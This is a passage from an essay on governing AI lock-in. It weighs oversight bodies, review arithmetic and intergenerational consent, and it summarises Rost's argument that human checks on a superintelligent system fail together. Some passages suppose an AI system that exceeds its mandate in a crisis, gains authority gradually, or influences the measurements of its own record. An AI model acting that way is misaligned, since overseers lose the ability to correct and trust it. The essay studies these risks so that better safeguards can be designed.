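In another case, elected assemblies and voters adopt a constitutional clause that forbids using AI to keep a defeated government in office, and a *clause court* protects the clause.

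Finally, a *values council* of eminent experts chooses the principles that AI systems will enforce on all later generations.

Four of the criteria separate these bodies fairly quickly.

| Tucker's criterion | Safety inspectorate | Clause court | Values council |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Yes, as a number, though better training methods will make the number out of date | Mostly, since people can see whether a defeated government has left | No, since choosing the goal is the council's job |
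| Politicians have trouble committing to a settled policy | Yes. They may relax the limit to win an election or overtake a rival | Yes. A government that expects to lose has reason to weaken the clause | No. There is no settled policy for them to abandon |
| The instruments should work, and outside experts can assess them | Partly. Inspectors can count chips, but many of the experts work for AI companies | Partly. Court orders work while officials obey them, but AI enforcement is untried | No. Nobody can test a method that has to work forever |
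| Esteem can hold officials to the goal | Partly. Success means that nothing happens, which earns little praise | Yes. Other lawyers notice when a judge bends a clear text | No. Posterity's opinion comes too late to influence the members |

It is harder to judge whether people's preferences are stable. Hardly anyone wants an AI catastrophe, so the inspectorate starts from a widely shared goal. But people disagree about how much medical progress or income to give up for a lower risk, and their answers will change as they learn how large the risk is. A review every five years can take those changes into account.

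A broad constitutional process gives some evidence that support for a clause is stable, especially if the clause must win approval both before and after an election, but it can't show what people in 2300 will support. In 1800 many governments still permitted slavery and no country let women vote in national elections on the same terms as men, so permanently fixing rights that year would have been a serious mistake. The clause about defeated governments is more likely than most to keep its support, because later generations can accept it while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

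The values council fails this test. If people's values were already stable, there would be little need to fix them in place. A defender might answer that the council would look for values that everybody would accept after enough reflection. Such values may exist, but the obvious way to find out is to let people reflect, which requires leaving the question open.

Tucker also rules out delegating decisions that shift political power or involve big choices about distribution and values. Even a seemingly neutral limit on computing power may let weaker companies catch up with the leader, or protect the leader from newcomers who would need a larger model to compete. Exemptions could be worth billions of dollars. The inspectorate meets this criterion only if legislators decide these matters themselves and leave it no discretion over exemptions.

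The clause court would fail a literal reading of the condition against shifting political power, because a ruling that a government must leave office does shift it. This does not disqualify the court, since Tucker treats constitutional courts separately, as guardians. But it does mean that the court's authority has to come from the people who adopted the clause, as it does for existing constitutional courts.

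The values council would move power from everyone who will ever live to perhaps a dozen people, however fair its procedures. Tucker's principles, as reprinted by Money and Banking, do allow for absolute limits on an agency's powers, which nobody should override even in a disaster. But those limits restrain an unelected body, while the council's decision would restrain the public.

The three differ most in continuing oversight. A legislative committee can question the inspectors, read their confidential reports and change the limit. Its main difficulty is that it may rely on the inspectorate to judge whether the limit is still necessary, so it needs its own technical staff.

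Legislators have less control over the court that rules on the clause, since they shouldn't be able to punish judges for a ruling. They can still see how the clause works in practice and propose an amendment. If the clause is unamendable, they can discover that it is doing harm but have no lawful way to stop the harm.

The values council could disband the day after its decision, so any useful oversight would have to happen before the decision, perhaps through public drafts and a vote in the legislature. But if the legislature could reject the draft, the council would only be advising it.

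### Decisions that people can make only early

A supporter of permanent commitments could object that Tucker's criteria assume people can always wait, when some choices cannot be undone, whoever makes them. MacAskill cites estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light would use only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If settled systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first may keep them indefinitely. A government that refuses to make any permanent rule about space would then have accepted "finders keepers" without voting for it.

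Delay can also settle what people believe without anyone having decided that it should. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of people and an AI system that learn from one another's opinions, with each side treating the other's reports partly as new evidence. For 100 people and one AI system, the model implies that the group will settle confidently on a false belief if people and the system discount each other's reports by a factor of less than ten. Real people also get evidence from elsewhere, and it is still unknown how far this would counteract the feedback loop.

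Another danger is that people who refuse on principle to entrench anything may lose to less scrupulous people who act first. MacAskill describes how a government could reach "lock-in escape velocity" by securing its power for ten years, using that decade to secure the next 20, and using those to secure 40 more.

Moorhouse argues more precisely, in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with one. Suppose too that governments care about proportional gains, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each side as a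 guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), whereas an even split would give each of them 5,000.

Both sides should therefore want the split. If one side's chance of winning later rises to 95 percent, that side will value the gamble at about 6,310 units and refuse to share equally. Moorhouse concludes that the two powers must make such a deal early or they won't make one at all. He is unsure whether they could enforce it, but he is more hopeful than not.

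He generally defends these deals on the grounds that everyone involved gains by their own standards and nobody else loses. The example doesn't quite meet the second condition, because the two powers divide 10,000 units between themselves and leave nothing for other countries. People born later also inherit whatever share their ancestors happened to negotiate.

Even so, the argument is a good one for some early commitments, because two competing powers are probably safer than one ruler without rivals. It is much weaker as an argument for a values council, because the parties can negotiate a division of resources without asking experts to choose anyone's values, and each side can still change its mind about how to use its share.

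A ban on a technology that might kill everyone is similar, since it preserves all the choices that extinction would take away. It needs to last only until people know how to lift it safely. The fear that bad rulers might otherwise entrench themselves first can justify rules that stop anyone from doing so, but it can't justify entrenching one's own values because, as MacAskill points out, a fascist who feared liberal democracy could reason the same way.

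### When reviews help and when they hurt

People who want a rule to be permanent often fear that later generations will change it for the worse. A small calculation with assumed numbers shows when that fear is justified.

Suppose a rule has a 10 percent chance of being wrong when people adopt it. If the rule is permanent, that chance never changes. If people instead review it every ten years, assume that each review corrects a wrong rule half the time and spoils a right one 2 percent of the time. Let w be the chance that the rule is wrong before a review. Afterwards, the chance is

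0.5w + 0.02(1 − w)

The first review reduces the error rate from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, and the second reduces it to about 5.3 percent. With further reviews, the rate settles at 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8 percent, where corrections and new mistakes balance.

This assumes that the next review can correct a spoiled rule as easily as one that was wrong from the start. If nobody can restore a spoiled rule, perhaps because the mistake was to release something that people cannot take back, a right rule has only a 13 percent chance of surviving 100 reviews (0.98 to the 100th power).

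| Years since adoption | Chance that a permanent rule is right | Chance that a reviewed rule is right, if later reviews can repair any mistake | Chance that a reviewed rule is right, if nobody can restore a spoiled rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| 50 | 90% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| 60 | 90% | 96.1% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 96.2% | 13.3% |

The answer therefore depends on which mistakes people can repair. If they can repair all of them, they should never stop reviewing. If they can't repair a rule that a review has spoiled, they do best to hold two reviews, which find most of the original mistakes, and then stop. Between these cases, if reviews have the same chance of repairing a rule that was wrong from the start as one that a review spoiled, regular review beats permanence in the long run as long as that chance is above 18 percent.

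The procedure for changing the rule matters as much as the number of reviews. Suppose that people may change a rule only if two reviews in a row favour the change, much as Spain requires votes before and after an election. If the reviews are independent, a right rule survives 100 reviews about 96 percent of the time, even when nobody can restore it after a change. Correcting a wrong rule takes six reviews on average instead of two. In practice, the same party or popular error may dominate both reviews, so they will not be fully independent and the protection would be weaker.

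For a safety limit, this suggests making the rule harder to relax than to tighten. If the legislature tightens the limit by mistake, companies lose money and patients may wait longer for new drugs. These harms are serious, but the next review can relax the limit again. Relaxing it by mistake could cause a disaster that prevents any further review.

Making a rule about values permanent is usually the mistake that people can't repair. Later generations can reject bad values adopted by an ordinary vote, as long as they still have open debate and fair elections. The exception is when a generation imposes its own values permanently. A permanent rule against doing that is easier to justify than one that fixes any particular set of values.

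The calculation also does not account for learning. Later reviewers who understand AI better should catch more mistakes and cause fewer. But the calculation assumes that reviewers can tell a right rule from a wrong one. They might lose that ability if an AI system enforced the rule and understood its effects much better than they did.

### Checks that fail together

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines what happens to familiar methods of oversight when the overseers can no longer judge the body they oversee. He imagines a superintelligent AI system with authority over one area, such as checking treaty compliance. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and must reauthorise it periodically. He assumes that the system tries to do its job, so the problems he finds do not come from a hostile AI.

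Rost judges the arrangement on six points: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether they can contest its power, whether it stays within its scope, and how well everything else would function if it failed. He uses central banks as his baseline for accountability. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them when their terms end.

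With a superintelligent system, published reasons, testimony and the power to replace the system could all fail as checks at once, because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate the system independently. People need to be able to follow its reasons, recognise a bad answer in its testimony, and know that it has done badly before they can sensibly replace it.

Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each miss 20 percent of serious errors. If they fail independently, only 0.8 percent of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three miss the same errors because the overseers cannot understand them, 20 percent get through. The government would still have three oversight procedures, but the second and third would catch nothing that the first had missed.

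People can trust a doctor whose reasoning they don't follow if the doctor has a good record. Rost accepts that such a record is the most promising defence of AI authority, but it has to be measured, and a superintelligent system could anticipate and influence the measurements. The system might even be the only party able to tell whether the measurements still captured what people cared about.

Rost also explains how a limited mandate could grow without anyone breaking the law. Legislators might hand over more tasks because the system had done the first ones well. In a crisis, the system might exceed its powers, and people grateful for the result might approve the breach afterwards. The mandate could also grow because many problems cross the boundaries between fields. By contrast, a Roman dictator's emergency powers lasted at most six months, and Cincinnatus gave them up after 16 days in 458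 BC. In Rost's view, the Roman dictatorship worked while other Romans could judge a dictator's conduct and punish one who stayed too long.

Rost himself raises the objection that his framework guarantees its result, because it applies standards from democratic theory to something that by definition exceeds human understanding. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet the standard for accountability. This is a fair defense of the standards, but the definition still partly guarantees the result. Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for oversight to work, so it is true by definition that oversight fails beyond that point. His more useful finding is that several protections depend on one ability, so a government could lose them together after years in which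 each seemed sound.

He may also underestimate how much people can judge without understanding. Anyone can see whether an election took place, whatever system organised it. A simple program can check a mathematical proof that its users could never have found. Giving the system authority that expires on a fixed date also makes the overseers' job easier, since they don't have to prove that the system has failed. The system has to persuade them to renew its authority, although a superintelligent one might be very persuasive.

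Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't inspect from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access. Better research tools may let people inspect the first kind. For the second, Abiri suggests substitutes when explaining every output isn't feasible: stable public principles about what the system will and won't do, short letters of reasons for important decisions, and a reliable way to ask for a second look. These would help more with individual decisions, where the person affected can often tell that something has gone wrong, than with a decision about values whose effects unfold over centuries.

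The argument also applies to rulers who are not superintelligent. If human experts chose permanent values and left AI systems to enforce them, people living 200 years later might not understand those systems. They would still depend on the systems to tell them what the rules meant, whether the rules were working and whether anyone had tampered with them.

### Could AI help the overseers?

The natural answer to Rost is to give the overseers AI systems of their own. A legislative committee could use one to search an inspectorate's records or explain a technical argument in plain language. Rost himself suggests that several AI systems with different goals might check one another, which would at least avoid a single point of failure.

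How much this helps depends on how differently the systems fail. Suppose one AI auditor misses 10 percent of serious faults. Adding a second auditor that fails independently would reduce this to 1 percent, but adding one with exactly the same weaknesses would leave it at 10 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both share the same assumptions and blind spots. Companies often train their models on similar data with similar methods, so even systems from rival companies may share weaknesses.

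Overseers could reduce the problem by using auditors from different countries, rewarding each for finding faults the others missed, and planting known errors to see which auditors catch them. Planted errors are a good test, but only for errors that people know how to make, and the important failure might be one that nobody thought to plant.

Heavy reliance on AI could also make people worse overseers. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes how people who delegate to AI at first get the same results with less effort. As delegation spreads, they notice fewer errors and lose some of the skill needed to judge the results, so choices that may be sensible for each person lead to a bad result overall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a partial remedy in which people rebuild expertise by practising on AI-generated cases, much as pilots train in simulators. A committee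 could require its staff to judge some cases without AI every year.

AI assistance therefore probably extends the range of systems that people can oversee, and it may be good enough for the safety inspectorate. Different auditors can check the records to see whether a company exceeded a limit on computing power. Advice about permanent values is harder to check because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. If two AI advisers disagree about what people in 2300 should value, the committee still has to choose between them, and if they agree, it may only be because they had similar training.

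AI help with a permanent commitment would also have to keep working forever. If a legislature discovers that its AI auditors were unreliable, it can replace them and reopen their cases, but it could not change a permanent decision they had approved.

### People who cannot consent

Even perfect oversight by people alive today would exclude nearly everyone a permanent decision affects. But nobody consents to the laws in force when they are born, so a lack of consent isn't enough to condemn a commitment. What people can do about the laws they inherit matters more.

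In a 1789 letter to Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that no law or constitution should last more than about 19 years without renewal, because he had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. Madison replied that laws that kept expiring would unsettle property and encourage conflict, and that later generations inherit improvements as well as burdens. He also thought that people who leave a law in force can be taken to have agreed to it.

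Madison's reply is a reasonable defence of ordinary constitutions, but his point about silent agreement holds only if people could repeal the law. If AI systems will enforce a rule whatever anyone does, people's silence is no evidence of whether they accept it. Majone cites the political scientist Juan Linz's definition of democracy as government *pro tempore* (for a time). If a choice of values could never be repealed, the generation that made it would govern permanently.

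Later approval could be even less informative than silence. MacAskill expects that rulers will be able to choose the preferences of the AI minds they create, and perhaps eventually of human children. A dictatorship might then need no secret police, because its subjects would sincerely support it. Even in a free society, moral progress might stop if parents and companies all passed on the morals of their own day very accurately, because progress may depend on new people who look at old questions without settled opinions.

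Trusts offer another way to think about people who can't consent. In the fiduciary theory of government that Rost describes, the governed need not choose the person who acts for them, but that person must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable. Parents decide for a baby on similar terms, and their authority ends when the child grows up. A generation that made permanent choices for its descendants would be acting as their guardian, but the descendants could never end its authority over those choices.

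English private law long limited this kind of control by the dead. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a person could usually leave the future ownership of property undecided for no longer than the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years. Charitable trusts, the most durable arrangement in this part of the law, may last indefinitely, but courts can adapt them. If the original purpose becomes impossible, a court can redirect the money to a similar one, as with a fund for ransoming sailors from pirates when there are no captives left.

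A permanent commitment is easier to defend to later generations if they would have reason to accept it whatever they came to value. Avoiding extinction meets this test, as does keeping some peaceful way to replace those in power. More detailed commitments are riskier, because a clause that required elections every four years might prevent people in 2300 from adopting a better way to replace governments that nobody has yet invented. The founders could protect the ability to remove a government and leave the method open, though judges would then have more to interpret.

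### Designs that come closer

Some arrangements could get part of the benefit of permanence while letting people correct mistakes later. The most basic is to separate setting a rule from applying it. A legislature or constitutional assembly would choose the rule, the safety inspectorate or the clause court would apply it, and a third body would report on whether it still worked. No group could then both widen its own mandate and approve the change.

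AI systems should also separate enforcement from interpretation. In the lock-in example, the original AGI both enforces the constitution and decides what it means. The founders' understanding of the text would therefore govern permanently, along with any errors in how they trained the system. A safer design would have the AI monitor compliance and living judges decide disputed meanings. This arrangement would be less permanent because judges change their minds, which is an advantage for questions of value.

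If a commitment expired unless renewed, each generation would decide whether to keep it. This works well for rules whose accidental loss would do little harm. But a deadlocked legislature might let a ban on a catastrophic technology lapse without deciding that it was safe to lift. Such a ban should stay in force until legislators replace it, and the law should require them to hold a public vote on it every few years.

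Moorhouse considers staged agreements between great powers, such as a treaty that covers only the resources they expect to use within 20 years and commits them to negotiate again near the end of that period. He points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica would be. No country asked for a review. The parties had instead negotiated an indefinite ban on mining in 1991, once they knew more.

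Antarctica was a fairly easy case, because no party could gain decisive power there in 30 years. Moorhouse notes that an expiring AI treaty may encourage a race, since each side wants to be stronger when negotiations reopen. The stronger side could then demand much better terms. Inspections that kept growth balanced throughout the term would reduce this danger, as would leaving the old terms in force until both sides accepted new ones.

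A rule could be entrenched in stages. It could start as an ordinary law, require a larger majority to change after it passed one review, and become even harder to change after a second. People would then entrench a rule only after seeing how it worked, whereas most constitutions entrench rules first. In the earlier calculation, two reviews raised the chance that a rule was right from 90 percent to about 94 percent before anyone closed it to change.

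Both expiry and staged entrenchment are vulnerable to what MacAskill calls escape velocity, because rulers could use the years before a review to make sure they won it. Reviews would therefore have to follow elections that the current government did not control, and the rule should never give its beneficiaries new powers between stages. A reviewing body should also be able to reverse a stage, since otherwise each approval makes the next mistake harder to fix.

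Wide ratification addresses a different weakness, which is that a small group may choose a rule that suits itself. If many countries have to approve a commitment, delegates from countries that expect to lose from it have reason to look for hidden advantages for others. But approval by many countries today is weak evidence of what people who aren't yet born would accept. A renewal vote could partly make up for this by requiring a majority among voters who were too young to take part in the original decision.

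If changing a rule requires unanimity, as it mostly does under the European Central Bank's treaty, a single government that likes the rule can block any change. A global AI commitment could instead require very broad agreement to adopt and a smaller, though still large, majority to amend.

A commitment can also cover only part of what is at stake. Moorhouse suggests capping early private deals, for instance by letting people stake no more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. Governments could likewise leave most star systems unallocated until later generations can take part. He also suggests that the parties let a future AI model cancel a deal if it finds that one of them badly misjudged the terms. This might work for a contract between two people who both trust the model. But if a commitment binds everyone, whoever trained the model could gain a veto over all later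 generations, so a human assembly should have to confirm the cancellation.

With these changes, the safety inspectorate could meet most of Tucker's criteria, and the clause court could have about as good a claim to authority as the better constitutional courts. The values council could use the same designs only if it gave up the power that set it apart. It could then publish arguments, draft principles and advise the assemblies that voted on them, and later assemblies could decide that the experts had been wrong.
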